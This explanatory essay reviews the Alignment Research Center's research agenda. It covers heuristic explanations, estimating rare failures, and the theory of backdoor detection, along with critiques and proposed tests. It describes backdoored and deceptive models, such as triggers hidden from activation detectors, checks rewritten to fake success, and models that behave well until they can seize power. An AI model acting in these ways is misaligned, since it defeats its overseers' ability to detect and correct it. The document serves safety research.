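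In one example, the robber takes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock, which passes the hardness check. The protector has already rewritten the other two checks to always give the answers expected for a diamond, so all three checks pass. In another dataset, GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI that has a profit target and sometimes deceives its auditors instead of making the money.

A method gets trusted examples, where the checks are always right, and harder examples without labels. For the diamond programs, there are 5,000 trusted examples and 20,000 harder ones. In 10% of the harder examples, all the checks pass although the diamond is missing. The score is the chance that the method rates a real success higher than a fake one. The researchers also trained a model on the true labels to show how well a method could do.

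Roger and colleagues report that their techniques did better than simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of the best possible performance. They aimed to turn the model into a classifier for what really happened, without first explaining its predictions. The result shows that simple baselines could be improved on, but not that doing so requires a heuristic argument.

### When backdoor detection is provably possible

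Backdoors avoid the argument about what counts as normal, because whoever inserts one knows exactly which inputs should trigger it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied when a defender can detect a trigger as it arrives. They defined a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function f that answers 0 or 1.
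2. A random draw from the distribution determines the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a second function, f*, that gives a different answer on the trigger but differs from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender can examine the function in full. With unlimited computing time, its best chance of winning is roughly 1 − dε, ignoring a constant, where ε is the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects and d is the VC dimension of the class of functions. The VC dimension measures how flexible the class is, as the largest number of inputs to which its functions can give every possible combination of answers. The defender can therefore win reliably if the backdoor affects far fewer than 1 in d inputs.

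In the proof, the defender repeatedly learns a new function from small samples of the one it received, then takes a majority vote of the new functions on the suspicious input. The samples rarely include an input that the backdoor affects, so the new functions usually give f's original answer. If the vote disagrees with the received function's answer, the defender flags the input.

A defender with limited computing time can win whenever the functions are efficiently learnable, and sometimes when they are not. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can protect every circuit of reasonable size, because an attacker can scramble the circuit to hide the change. A fast detector that works on every possible network is therefore probably impossible.

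The closest thing to an explanation-based detector in the paper is a defence for decision trees. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time and follows a branch after each check until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. The defender counts the checks on the path and flags the input if there are too many.

For example, suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, the input bits are random, and the defender flags any path with at least 20 checks. A random input reaches a particular leaf that deep with probability at most 1/2²⁰, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1,000/2²⁰, or about 0.1%. The original and backdoored trees give different answers on every input that follows the same two paths as the trigger. If those paths had fewer than 40 checks in total, more than 1 in 2⁴⁰ inputs would follow both. A backdoor that affects at most 1 in 2⁴⁰ inputs must therefore have paths with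 at least 40 checks in total. The trigger was random, so its path in the original tree almost certainly has fewer than 20. Its path in the backdoored tree then has more than 20, and the defender flags it.

This defence examines how the tree reaches its answer, which takes about as long as running the tree once and needs no other inputs. For this one simple class of functions, it is provably faster than any defence that first learns the function from examples.

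Extending this to other functions is much harder. Thomas Read found a backdoored logical formula in which, on random inputs, every gate receives each combination of its input values at least an eighth of the time, so the trigger doesn't produce a rare combination at any gate. A detector that checks each part separately for unusual values would miss the trigger, although rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes it. A backdoor in a neural network could evade a detector of unusual activations in a similar way.

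Christiano and colleagues treat backdoors as an analogy for a model that behaves well only in training. The analogy has an important flaw, because the attacker in their game has to use a random trigger, while a deceptive model's trigger would come from its architecture and training data. They worry that a defence based on relearning the function would depend on the trigger being random, and that relearning could reproduce the deception. A mechanistic defence might carry over better to deceptive models, but they had few examples of one. They also suggest giving the defender a record of how the function was built. For example, in their proof about scrambled circuits, the defender could easily find the trigger if given the secret key the attacker used to build the backdoor.

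## Whether the payoff has to wait for the theory

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no working anomaly detector, and the largest trained network for which it has a competitive estimate has 32 parameters. So most of the practical benefit it hopes for is still to come, and critics doubt that much of it can arrive before the whole theory works. David Matolcsi, who worked on the theory at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, gives the most detailed reasons for doubt in three posts, which ARC's *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* recommends to readers who want to understand the objections.

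Matolcsi gives the full plan roughly no chance of working, while his colleagues usually gave it 10 to 20%. He warns that he never fully understood how Christiano and Xu saw the plan, so some of his objections may have answers he missed. He thinks ARC could still find a useful technique along the way, as interpretability researchers found sparse autoencoders. His arguments concern the larger goal, a reliable way to work out how a powerful model will behave.

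### Building the explanation during training

The matching sampling principle implies only that a suitable explanation exists, but a developer would have to find it. In *ARC progress update* (2025), Eric Neyman gives a second version of the principle, called "train and explain". Let r be the random seed of a training run, which determines the starting weights and the random choices of data. A training algorithm A turns the seed into weights, θ = A(r). The conjecture is that for every A there is an explaining algorithm B that turns the same seed into a short explanation, π = B(r), that lets the estimator meet the same three conditions as before, except that the error is now averaged over random seeds as well as random contexts.

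Because B has the seed, it can follow the training run and add to the explanation as structure appears in the weights. Neyman expects that for any limit on A's time or memory, some B can do its job within the same limit. If building the explanation takes as much computation as training the model, the total computation doubles. Neyman calls this an alignment tax of 100% and considers it well worth it to avoid a catastrophe.

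Watching the training run can also reveal things that the finished weights do not. Suppose a training algorithm tries 1,000 random networks and keeps the one with the highest average output. If the averages follow a bell curve, the winner's average will be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, although nothing in its structure explains why. An explaining algorithm that watched the training can record how the network was selected. The estimator has no quick way to check this record, but Neyman thinks it doesn't need one, because the accuracy guarantee already covers whatever the explaining algorithm writes.

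That guarantee holds on average over training runs, so it allows large errors on a few of them. Under the conjecture, someone would still have to write B, but only once for each training algorithm rather than for each model.

Neyman tentatively suggests that an explanation could be a compressed version of the network. An estimator that works on networks with no structure might then work on the compressed form of any other network. He doesn't know whether an algorithm looking for the explanation would have time to find the compression. Mike Winer, a physicist who wrote the Alignment Research Center's 2026 overview, illustrates the difficulty with AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed completely determine its weights, but recovering the weights this way means repeating the training. Winer suggests that the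 explanation might instead be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before.

There is also a practical problem if a company keeps building on a base model that it trained years earlier, before ARC's method existed. As Matolcsi understands it, this could be fatal to the plan, and the company might have to train a new base model from scratch. At Neyman's rate, the extra cost would then be twice that of the original training run.

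### Whether the search would be affordable

ARC can accept explanations that are as hard to find as the model was to train. Matolcsi's first argument is that they could be much harder:

1. The search for an explanation has a limited budget, set as a share of the model's training cost.
2. A model uses many facts without having any deeper account of them.
3. A measure of explanation quality that rewards deeper accounts will send the search after them.
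4. Finding those accounts can cost far more than training the model did.

The search may therefore run out of budget before it reaches anything relevant to safety. Matolcsi's example is a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not a theory connecting the two. An explanation that derived both from gravity would seem better than one that listed them separately. But a search for Newton's theory could use up its budget on physics the model never learned.

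The third premise depends on how ARC measures explanations, and ARC has since changed its approach. Christiano replied to the post in 2026, after returning to ARC. He wrote that ARC no longer plans to divide a limited budget among the things it wants explained. It now imagines a series of estimators with increasing computing budgets. The estimators need no explanation for a random network. For a structured network with a trillion parameters, one explanation of about the same size should be enough to answer typical questions. The explanation would contain only what training built into the network, and the estimator would work out the unstructured details itself as its budget grew.

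This removes the reason to search for a theory of gravity, but it doesn't show that finding the rest of the explanation is practical. Christiano bases his hope on the history of mathematics, where people have usually managed to explain the patterns they found. Matolcsi offers a possible exception, the Hadamard conjecture, which says that square grids of 1s and −1s whose rows are all perpendicular to one another exist for every size divisible by four. Mathematicians overwhelmingly believe it, but ARC's researchers couldn't find a simple argument for it. Neither this case nor a list of successes from mathematics does much to settle how hard it is to explain neural networks. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano writes that ARC is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training does.

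### What a partial explanation could miss

An explanation that is practical to compute might still leave out the dangerous part of a model. Some regularities, which Matolcsi calls empirical regularities, have no explanation inside the network, so any explanation has to take them as given. For example, GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and nothing in its weights explains the 2008 election. "The model behaves well when asked to" is also a regularity in the training data. If an explanation can take that as given too, it will look equally complete for a safe model and for one that behaves well only until it has a chance to seize power.

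Starting the search with whatever matters most to average performance makes this worse. If the error on each input is between 0 and 1, a hidden branch that runs on one input in a million can change the average error by at most one millionth, so the search gives explaining that branch almost no priority.

ARC considered using a catastrophe detector to direct the search toward deception. A weaker, trusted model with plenty of time to think would judge each action of the stronger model, and the explanation would have to show why the weaker model so rarely judges an action "catastrophic". But according to Matolcsi, ARC had no plan for tracing these judgments back to the relevant parts of the stronger model.

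Christiano answered in 2026 that ARC will take nothing about a pure computation as given. In 2025 its researchers thought they might have to accept facts like "a queen is worth nine pawns" without explanation. They now expect an estimator to calculate how much losing a queen lowers a chess program's chance of winning, and to do so more accurately than playing out games would. Only facts about the outside world would come from data, and ARC would prefer the simplest ones. That preference would allow "Obama follows Barack", which takes up a tiny part of the network, but rule out "This model always behaves well", which is about as complicated as the model itself.

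Another reader suggested that explanations could copy training, which somehow stores "Obama follows Barack" as a bare fact without anyone deciding it should. Matolcsi disagreed, replying that training finds what helps performance, but an explanation must also reveal scheming that doesn't affect performance.

His reply is strongest for a branch that does nothing during training. If a model repeatedly reasons that good behaviour will help it gain power later, that reasoning helps produce its answers, so a full account of them must include it. A dormant branch contributes only a check for its trigger, which keeps coming out negative. Christiano's approach should still cover the branch, because it is meant to capture everything that training put into the weights. But a partial success is then less valuable, because explaining 99% of a network's structure gives little assurance if the trigger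 could be in the other 1%.

Christiano acknowledges that these changes make the programme look much more ambitious, but they also move the difficulty to an earlier stage, where it is easier to test. He expects that if ARC is going to fail, it will probably also fail on networks in well-defined settings, such as a Python interpreter, that involve no unknown data.

### Which inputs to use

Matolcsi's third post turns to low-probability estimation. Its argument about real inputs goes as follows:

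1. How often a model fails depends on its inputs as well as its weights.
2. Rare features of real inputs can be correlated in ways that the weights do not reflect.
3. A sample too small to contain a failure is usually too small to reveal those correlations.

Someone who understood the model perfectly could still get its failure rate wrong. Suppose a model behaves catastrophically only when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears in 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, the chance of all three is 8 × 10⁻¹². If they always occur together, it is 2 × 10⁻⁴, or 25 million times higher.

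ARC answered that its estimates need only be as good as what the model itself has learned about its inputs. A model that plans to act on a signal must have some expectation of seeing it. Matolcsi finds this standard reasonable for scheming, though he never worked out what it means for a model to know this. For ordinary accidents, he thinks the standard gives up most of the value, since a model will rarely have learned how often users will trigger its strange behaviour.

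Winer treats the inputs as a statistical problem. In his example, a network has a single input, drawn from a bell curve with known variance but unknown mean. One way to estimate the network's average output is to run it on T observed values of the input and average the results. Another is to use those values to estimate the mean of the curve, then calculate the average output from that curve. Both methods have errors that shrink in proportion to 1/T, but the second method's error is smaller.

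The gain can be large for rare events. If the true mean is 0, the variance is 1, and the network outputs 1 when its input is above 3, the squared error is about 0.00135/T for ordinary averaging and about 0.00002/T for the calculation, or 69 times smaller. But the calculation assumes that the inputs follow the bell curve. If 1% of them came from a curve three times as wide, a network with its threshold at 5 would output 1 about 1,700 times as often as the calculation implied, however many inputs the developer had collected.

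Winer considers it safe to learn about the data from samples because, unless someone has poisoned the data, nobody has optimised it to fool the model's developers, whereas training may have optimised the model to do so. That is a good reason to treat the data and the model differently, but it does not protect against an unintended mistake about the tail of the data, which could be just as large as one caused by deception.

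Tools outside the model raise similar problems. If a model uses a calculator or searches the web, an explanation of its success has to include facts about calculators or the web. Christiano would learn these facts from data and choose the ones that help predict the model's performance. He accepts that this choice again raises the question of how to allocate a limited budget. He says ARC has given this area less attention but that he feels "pretty good about it overall".

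### Estimates as a training signal

The true deployment distribution matters less if developers use the estimates only to improve the model. Neyman describes an adversarial scheme in which a detector C gives 1 for a catastrophic output and 0 for any other. One program chooses a distribution of inputs D to maximise

E[C(M(x))], with x drawn from D,

while training adjusts the model M to minimise it. As in Hilton's newspaper example, the attacker needs only a kind of input on which the estimated chance is relatively high, not an actual trigger. This addresses his concern that a failure that is rare in testing can become much more common when the inputs change.

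Matolcsi thinks this could be promising, especially with much simpler tools than ARC has in mind. He doubts the ambitious version, because the attacker has to describe a complicated distribution in which every sample looks realistic. Training hard against an imperfect estimate could also produce a model that lowers the estimate without becoming safer.

His hardest case is an old example of Christiano's, a model that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number used as a cryptography challenge. If a distribution contains random guesses at one of the factors, the chance of a correct guess is roughly 10⁻³⁰⁸. Even a perfect estimate of that probability would be far too small to influence training. Training on the logarithm of the probability would make the signal larger, but the estimate would need a small relative error, and the matching sampling principle bounds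 only absolute error.

Neyman recognises the problem in a footnote. He writes that the scheme must allow distributions that nobody can feasibly sample from, such as inputs that contain the correct factors. People can describe such a distribution in a sentence, and a deductive estimator might be able to use the description. When Matolcsi wrote his post, he knew of no proposed solution.

Matolcsi also doubts that ARC could make the estimates even with a simple distribution. Suppose ChatGPT is given ten random dictionary words, and we want to estimate how likely it is to write at least 100 words that end in a particular threat. The input distribution is completely specified, but the model could reach that ending in so many ways that he considers a reliable estimate clearly impossible. This is only his intuition, and researchers are already developing samplers that steer long responses towards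 rare outcomes. If those samplers improve, they could produce some of these estimates before ARC's theory does.

### The defence of an intermediate goal

An ARC researcher answered Matolcsi's first post by defending a more limited goal, but stressed that this was a personal view. In the researcher's view, the best case for the programme depends on developing a formal framework for heuristic arguments that ARC can convincingly apply to neural networks. It doesn't depend on low-probability estimation or anomaly detection, which mainly help to refine the plans. The researcher thought such a framework would probably be useful for something, just as a complete human understanding of a network would be.

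Matolcsi replied that even this goal requires a way to handle empirical regularities. He asked for an example of a framework that avoided the problem and still had many uses. After discussing it with others, the ARC researcher conceded that Matolcsi was "basically right", because any model realistic enough to raise alignment problems will have learned from real data.

They had found only one possible exception, which was to estimate the chance of a formally defined catastrophe on a formally defined distribution. A second network could generate the inputs from random noise, making the whole problem mathematical. They did not find this compelling, because it would limit the method's uses, and because the generator would itself have learned from real data and so would need explaining too. The researcher still thought it easier to solve formal explanation first, but agreed that ARC should work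 on both to some extent.

This concession, which predates the matching sampling principle, is good evidence that reaching the intermediate goal would not by itself make deployed models safer. Even so, a framework that worked on networks trained in formal settings would be a major scientific result. Matolcsi said he would be "extremely impressed and surprised" by a method that could explain several networks trained on different algorithmic tasks, and that it would give him hope for realistic cases.

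Neyman claims that the matching sampling principle gives ARC a standard it can check through experiments or proofs. The contest results support him, since anyone can now see where cumulant propagation beats sampling and where it loses. Such a standard makes failure easier to notice, but it brings a practical benefit closer only if what it measures is useful.

### From random networks to a deployed model

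Winer notes that Matolcsi's posts predate much of what ARC now considers central, including the matching sampling principle. Winer's own account of the plan covers training through deployment. ARC would monitor training, turn new structure into advice for an estimator, combine the estimator with a description of real inputs, estimate the chance of catastrophe, and train the model to reduce it. The table follows these steps and includes optional anomaly detection.

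| Step | Progress by 2026 | Possible use without the later steps |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate random networks | Beats sampling on wide networks of moderate depth | Faster numerical estimates in other fields |
| Turn learned structure into advice | No non-trivial case fully understood | Predicting networks trained in formal settings, such as chess |
| Describe real inputs | Simple examples and a list of technical questions | Better statistical estimates when the form of the data is known |
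| Define what counts as a good outcome | Very little recent work | A slow catastrophe detector that other safety methods could use |
| Detect anomalies (optional) | No precise conjecture | A filter for suspicious outputs |
| Train against the estimate | One small test, slightly worse than ordinary training | None without a reliable estimator |

The first step is the easiest to share, and Winer suggests asking academics to extend the work to transformers, Turing machines or problems in condensed matter physics. Better estimates in those areas would be a payoff, though not for safety.

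The second step would change the most. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says that an explanation of a chess network should let an estimator predict how often the network wins. The estimator would also give the network a lower chance of winning in positions where it deliberately played badly, without anyone having to define "trying". Chess avoids the data problem because none of this requires a model of human users, but Christiano expects the central problem, explaining the network, to be just as hard as it is for a language model.

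Winer considers the definition of a good outcome the most neglected part of the plan. This part requires a mathematically precise function that scores a model's outputs, even if the function is too slow to use in practice. The function also has to distinguish actions that make the world better from actions that persuade the user that the world is better. He says ARC won't be able to test its ideas about this for years, because the tests need tools from the earlier steps.

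Winer therefore answers some of Matolcsi's objections better than others. He gives ARC a definite target for estimation and a first approach to real data, but he calls his own thoughts on finding explanations half-baked.

### What other researchers think

Outside assessments are mostly comments and short descriptions. One reader of *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* called heuristic arguments a highly useful direction, but had seen no results that justified making them the foundation of such an ambitious plan. The reader compared the plan to Stephen Wolfram's hope of deriving all of physics from simple computational rules. Comments on the post argued for a less ambitious version that would test the statistical assumptions other researchers make about models and bring theorists into closer contact with people who study real networks. Such work could produce useful results much sooner, because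 it would improve existing methods instead of replacing them.

*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, by a visiting researcher with a background in statistical physics, is more favourable. It praises ARC for having a clear story about how its work could help align superhuman AI and concrete toy problems to work on now. The post compares the approach to bridge building, where engineers calculate why a bridge should stand instead of relying on how rarely bridges fall. But engineers have tested theories of materials and loads, and ARC is still looking for the equivalent. The visitor spent only two weeks there, at Winer's invitation, so the post is better evidence about how ARC works than about whether its plan will succeed.

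Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* describes the hoped-for result as alignment methods that are certified in the worst case and readable by people. "Readable" is misleading, because ARC expects its explanations to be unreadable. An engineer therefore could not look through a half-finished explanation for useful ideas, as they might with ordinary interpretability research. A program would have to turn the explanation into an estimate before it could be useful.

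Readers of *Returning to ARC* raised other doubts. One argued that whether an action serves a person's intentions depends on the person and the situation, so no analysis of the weights could settle it. This objection applies to using explanations alone, but Winer's plan also includes a separate definition of a good outcome. Another reader asked whether the approach would work for models that continue to learn after release. A third warned that compact explanations of how AI systems achieve difficult things could help developers build more capable ones, which would be an early but unwelcome payoff.

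### What is delayed by logic and what by slow progress

Some of the delay follows from the plan. A trustworthy estimate of how often a deployed model will cause a catastrophe requires an explanation of the model, a description of its inputs and a definition of catastrophe. Progress on one can't make up for lacking another. An explanation that leaves out an unknown part of the model is also of limited use against deliberate deception.

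The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) choice of problem also delays the payoff. ARC says on its research page that developers may manage to adapt when current methods fail, but having scalable methods ready in advance would reduce the risk. Christiano likewise presents ARC's approach as a backup. He gives a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and much of ARC's value depends on that happening. He estimates ARC's work over the next few years could reduce the risk of an AI takeover by about a fiftieth, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

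Other delays are just slow progress. Nothing in the plan prevents ARC from explaining the 432-parameter network before it has solved the problem of real data or defined a good outcome, and Christiano says explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. ARC has also been too optimistic before. Its early post *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divided the plan into defining explanations, finding them, and checking whether a particular behaviour happened for the explained reason. ARC considered finding explanations the main technical risk and expected significant progress on the other two within six months, but both remain unsolved years later.

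Smaller benefits do not have to wait for the full theory. Quadratic Logit Decomposition came from the presumption of independence and already gives rough estimates for small trained transformers. Contest entrants used partial propagation to make their samplers more accurate. Matolcsi is more hopeful about getting useful techniques like these from work on anomaly detection than from low-probability estimation. He would judge them by the ordinary standards of interpretability research, which means comparing them with existing simple methods.

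## What would count as decisive evidence

ARC's researchers and their critics disagree mostly about work that nobody has done yet. Experiments could settle much of the dispute if both sides agreed beforehand on what each result would mean. The estimation contest is a partial model for such experiments, because every program had the same budget and the final ranking depends on new networks. But it did not count the work that went into each program, and it used only random networks.

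### Conditions for a fair comparison

The cost of a mechanistic estimate should include the cost of finding the explanation. Otherwise a method could do nearly all of its work beforehand and look almost free. Suppose finding the explanation costs E, each estimate made with it costs G, and sampling to the same accuracy costs S. If G is less than S, the mechanistic method becomes cheaper overall after

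E/(S − G)

questions. An expensive explanation could therefore pay off in adversarial training, which asks a new question at every step, but not in a single safety test. Researchers should report E separately and say how many questions they expect the explanation to answer.

The baseline should be the best sampler, probe or detector available, tuned by someone who wants it to win. Beating naive sampling may only show that naive sampling is weak. Testing ARC's own "bold conjecture" also requires a strong baseline. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes the conjecture as the claim that, on every problem, mechanistic estimates improve faster than the best empirical method.

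Developers should finish their method, including any fitted constants, before they see the test networks. They should test it on several networks, because a lucky guess on one can look like understanding. For example, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a 432-parameter network that is right 95.3% of the time. A guess of 95% would have a squared error of 0.003², or 9 × 10⁻⁶, and sampling would need about 5,000 runs to do as well. Besides the noisy versions of this network, ARC has released five networks with the same design, trained from different random seeds. A good method should work on those too.

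Someone other than the method's developers should choose the problems, or both sides could agree on a range of widths, depths and tasks and publish every result. In the contest, sampling won on one shape of network and propagation on another, so a test on a single shape could have supported either side.

Finally, outsiders should be able to repeat the result. One reader of *Returning to ARC* claimed to have calculated the 432-parameter network's accuracy from its weights. According to a summary the reader had an AI model write, the accuracy was 0.953019 and sampling gave exactly the same figure. But sampling would need about 45 billion runs to reduce its typical error to one millionth, so the match may only mean that both figures came from the same inputs. The reader kept the code private but offered to show it to ARC. Outsiders also need to be able to judge whether a method is mechanistic,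 so ARC would have to write down its rule for deciding this before the test.

### Four tests

The table lists four possible tests, from the weakest to the strongest.

| Test | Result that would favour ARC | Result that would count against ARC |
|---|---|---|
| Random recurrent network | The error is no larger than a tuned sampler's at any budget | The estimates stop improving with more computation, and repeated attempts don't fix this |
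| Small trained network | One automatic procedure matches sampling on networks trained from new seeds | Every network needs fresh human analysis, or explaining gets expensive much faster than training does |
| Rare failure in a trained language model | The estimates are accurate and cost less than the best importance sampler's | The sampler is as accurate for less, or the mechanistic estimates are often far too low |
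| Planted anomaly | The detector catches most anomalies that probes and standard detectors miss, with few false alarms | A newly tuned simple detector does as well, or the new detector flags most harmless surprises |

In the random networks ARC has studied most, each layer has its own weights. A recurrent network uses the same weights at every step, so the effects of their peculiarities can build up. In a network with one weight per step and no activation function, two steps with separate standard normal weights multiply the input by w₁w₂, which averages 0 over random draws. If the steps share a weight, they multiply the input by w², which is never negative and averages 1. An estimator that treated the steps as independent would estimate this average as 0 instead of 1.

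The Alignment Research Center expects random recurrent networks to be much harder than the networks it has handled so far, and thinks that solving them might be major progress toward the full matching sampling principle. Recurrent networks can in principle carry out any computation, so a random one may contain a meaningful program by chance. An estimator that worked for every program would also work for every network, because a network can be rewritten as a program. Without being given an explanation, such an estimator would probably have to search for structure itself.

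A practical test on random networks would be much weaker than decisive evidence. Most random networks contain no interesting program, so an estimator could do well on average and fail badly on the few that do. Researchers should publish the errors on the worst networks as well as the average error.

For the second test, the 432-parameter network from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a good choice because sampling can measure its accuracy with little compute and there would be little doubt about which method had won. ARC expects that a successful method would have to both recognise features and check cases, mostly automatically. Results at several sizes, such as 32, 120 and 432 parameters, would be more informative than one success because they would show whether the work needed to explain a network grows faster than the work needed to train it, which is ARC's condition for giving up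 on a method.

### A failure with probability 10⁻⁸

Suppose a language model fails on one input in 100 million, and its developers want to estimate that probability to within about 10%. The typical relative error of naive sampling is about 1/√(pN), so the number of runs they need is

N = 1/(p × 0.1²) = 1/(10⁻⁸ × 10⁻²) = 10¹⁰.

If a model fails about once in 100 million runs, ten billion runs would produce about 100 failures, with a typical error of 10%. The brute-force count in ARC's 2024 experiment used 4.3 billion inputs, which would produce about 43 failures, with a typical error of 15%. The reference answer should be more accurate than the methods it is used to judge, so researchers would want about 100 billion runs, which would reduce the error to 3% but are practical only for small models.

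To beat naive sampling, a mechanistic estimate with 10% error would have to cost less than 10¹⁰ runs. Importance sampling could lower that limit enormously. If a sampler produced failures 1% of the time and every failure carried the same weight, it would need only about

1/(0.01 × 0.1²) = 10,000 runs.

If the weights' standard deviation were three times their mean, the sampler would need about 100,000 runs, plus some to find where the failures are. A heuristic-argument method could therefore have to beat a baseline that uses anywhere from about 10⁴ to 10¹⁰ runs, depending on how easily a sampler can find failing inputs.

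A method could satisfy the matching sampling principle without winning this test. A 10% error here corresponds to a tolerance of ε = 10⁻⁵, and at that tolerance the principle allows as much computation as 10¹⁰ runs, up to a constant factor.

The amount of computation needed for the explanation also matters. If a model is trained on 10 trillion tokens and processes 1,000 tokens in each run, ten billion runs would process as many tokens as training did. As a rule of thumb, training on a token takes about three times as much computation as running the model on it. An explanation that took as much computation as training would therefore take three times as much as estimating this probability by naive sampling. It would save computation only if the developers had more than three such questions or were interested in rarer failures. At a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, naive sampling would need 100 times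 as many runs.

The test should cover many kinds of failure and score the unadjusted estimates. The most informative cases would be failures that the best importance samplers miss but brute force can still count.

### An anomaly that simple detectors miss

In the fourth test, one team would train a model to reach its usual answer in an unusual way on certain inputs. Other teams would build detectors, all with the same trusted examples and the same information about the model. The test should include unfamiliar but harmless inputs, because a detector that flags everything unfamiliar would be of little use.

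If the organisers kept only the anomalies that a particular probe had missed, that probe would lose by construction. To avoid this, they could use one group of simple detectors to choose the anomalies, then invite other people to tune new detectors on the same kind of problem.

The test problems should also not use cryptography to hide the anomaly. Dunbar and Aaronson point out in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) that, in the worst case, an arbitrary model can be cryptographically obfuscated. Failure on such a problem would reveal little about ARC's plan, because that plan involves watching the model during training.

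ARC could not enter this test today, because it has no algorithm to submit. If it had one, a second round could test how the Alignment Research Center intends to use it. Let C(x) be 1 when a catastrophe detector flags the model's output, and A(x) be 1 when the output looks safe for an unusual reason. ARC would train the model to lower the average of

max(C(x), A(x)),

so that the model has to look safe for the usual reason. The organisers could then check whether this training removed the planted behaviour or only made it harder to detect.

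### What a failure would show

A failed test would not refute the matching sampling principle. The principle is that a suitable estimator and explanation exist, so a critic would have to rule out every possible estimator for some architecture. If an estimator does worse than sampling even with an explanation, the Alignment Research Center concludes that the explanation was incomplete. That may be true, but then no single result can contradict the principle. The principle is also harder to refute because the word "mechanistic" is undefined.

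Repeated failures would still be evidence against ARC's practical bet that explanations are affordable to find. Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone gives this bet a 40% chance of being right. They think ARC has a 50% chance of explaining the 432-parameter network within a year if the bet is right, and a 5% chance if it is wrong. After a year without success, they should lower their 40% to

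(0.4 × 0.5)/(0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.95) ≈ 26%.

How much a result should change a reader's view depends on how likely success seemed beforehand. A failure on the fourth test would currently be weak evidence, since almost nobody expects ARC to pass it soon.

### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

ARC has also proposed a more precise conjecture, which someone could in principle refute. Its paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason.

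The formal version concerns reversible circuits, which take 3n bits, return 3n bits, and never give the same output for two different inputs. The coincidence, called P, is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ such inputs, and a random output has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of ending in n zeros. With n = 10, about a million inputs each have a 1 in 1,024 chance, so we would expect about 1,024 of them to produce such an output. The probability that none do is roughly e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or less than 1 in 10⁴⁴⁴.

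Some circuits have property P for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones. The conjecture is that there is a fast checking program V, which reads a circuit and a proposed explanation, such that:

1. For every circuit with property P, there is a reasonably short explanation that V accepts.
2. For 99% of random circuits, there is no explanation that V accepts.

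The conjecture doesn't use the word "mechanistic", so nobody has to rely on ARC to interpret it. The 99% requirement allows some explanations that are persuasive but wrong. For instance, a circuit that leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest has property P with a probability of about 37%. V may have to accept all such circuits, including those without the property.

ARC had to discard its first version of the problem, which was meant to require explanations, because simple sampling could solve it without them. In that version, the coincidence was that a circuit always outputs 1, so a checker could run the circuit on a few random inputs and accept if every output was 1.

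ARC says that if the conjecture is false, it may lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense and change direction, unless the problem is a mistake in the wording that has nothing to do with explanations. Hilton says ARC would probably have to abandon the conjecture if property P were not rare. That seems unlikely, because Dunbar and Aaronson cite a proof that the outputs of random reversible circuits are nearly independent, which is enough to make P rare. A much stronger conjecture, that no efficient observer can tell these circuits from random permutations, is still wide open according to *On the pseudorandomness of simple quantum processes* (2026).

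Nobody appears to have published a counterexample to the principle. *refuting NCP*, a critical note, predicts that the principle holds for many roughly compressible systems but not in general. Finding a counterexample is difficult because a short proof that a circuit has property P could itself serve as the explanation. Neyman notes that a critic could instead prove that every checker misses some circuit, without identifying it. He also reports that when ARC generated small circuits with property P, the reason they had it was obvious on inspection. This is weak support for the principle, because structure could be much harder to see in large circuits.

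A full refutation would also be extremely hard to prove. If the 99% were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, the claim that every false statement of a certain kind has a short proof that it is false. NP = coNP would also make the weaker 99% version true, so refuting that version would disprove NP = coNP. Most experts doubt that NP = coNP, but nobody has disproved it. A refutation that relied on standard cryptographic assumptions is more realistic. ARC thinks the conjecture, if true, probably can't be proved from the usual axioms of mathematics, so the best support may be a checker that nobody can defeat.

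Dunbar and Aaronson propose a version for random neural networks and say they are agnostic about whether it is true. They use tanh activations because deep random ReLU networks tend to give similar outputs for different inputs. Their coincidence is that none of the 2ⁿ inputs made of 1s and −1s gives an output whose n entries are all negative. As stated, this doesn't look rare. If the outputs were independent, each input would have a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of giving an all-negative output, so networks would average one such input, and about 37% would have none. No checker could then accept all of those networks and reject 99% of random ones. Requiring only half of the entries to be negative should make the coincidence rare. ARC would want to exclude this kind of mistake in wording.

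One infinite family of unexplainable circuits would refute ARC's conjecture, even if training never produced anything similar. Dunbar and Aaronson therefore go too far when they write that if the conjecture is false, inscrutable circuits can be common and we should expect them inside AI models. A refutation would seriously undermine ARC's belief that every surprising computation has an explanation. It would do less damage to the plan to build explanations during training, since the record of training contains information that may be hard to recover from the finished circuit. Confirming the conjecture would not show that anyone can find explanations with reasonable effort.

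### Milestones and stopping conditions

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano calls ARC's programme a "specific and falsifiable technical bet" and says that if it fails, there is a significant probability that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months. He wrote this in mid-2026, so the period ends around the middle of 2027. He also says what ARC's most ambitious goals would require:

- an automatic and efficient way to find explanations for trained models;
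- a version that works for models trained on real-world data and separates what a model has learned about the world from how it computes;
- estimates as good as ARC is aiming for, including answers to questions that sampling can't practically answer.

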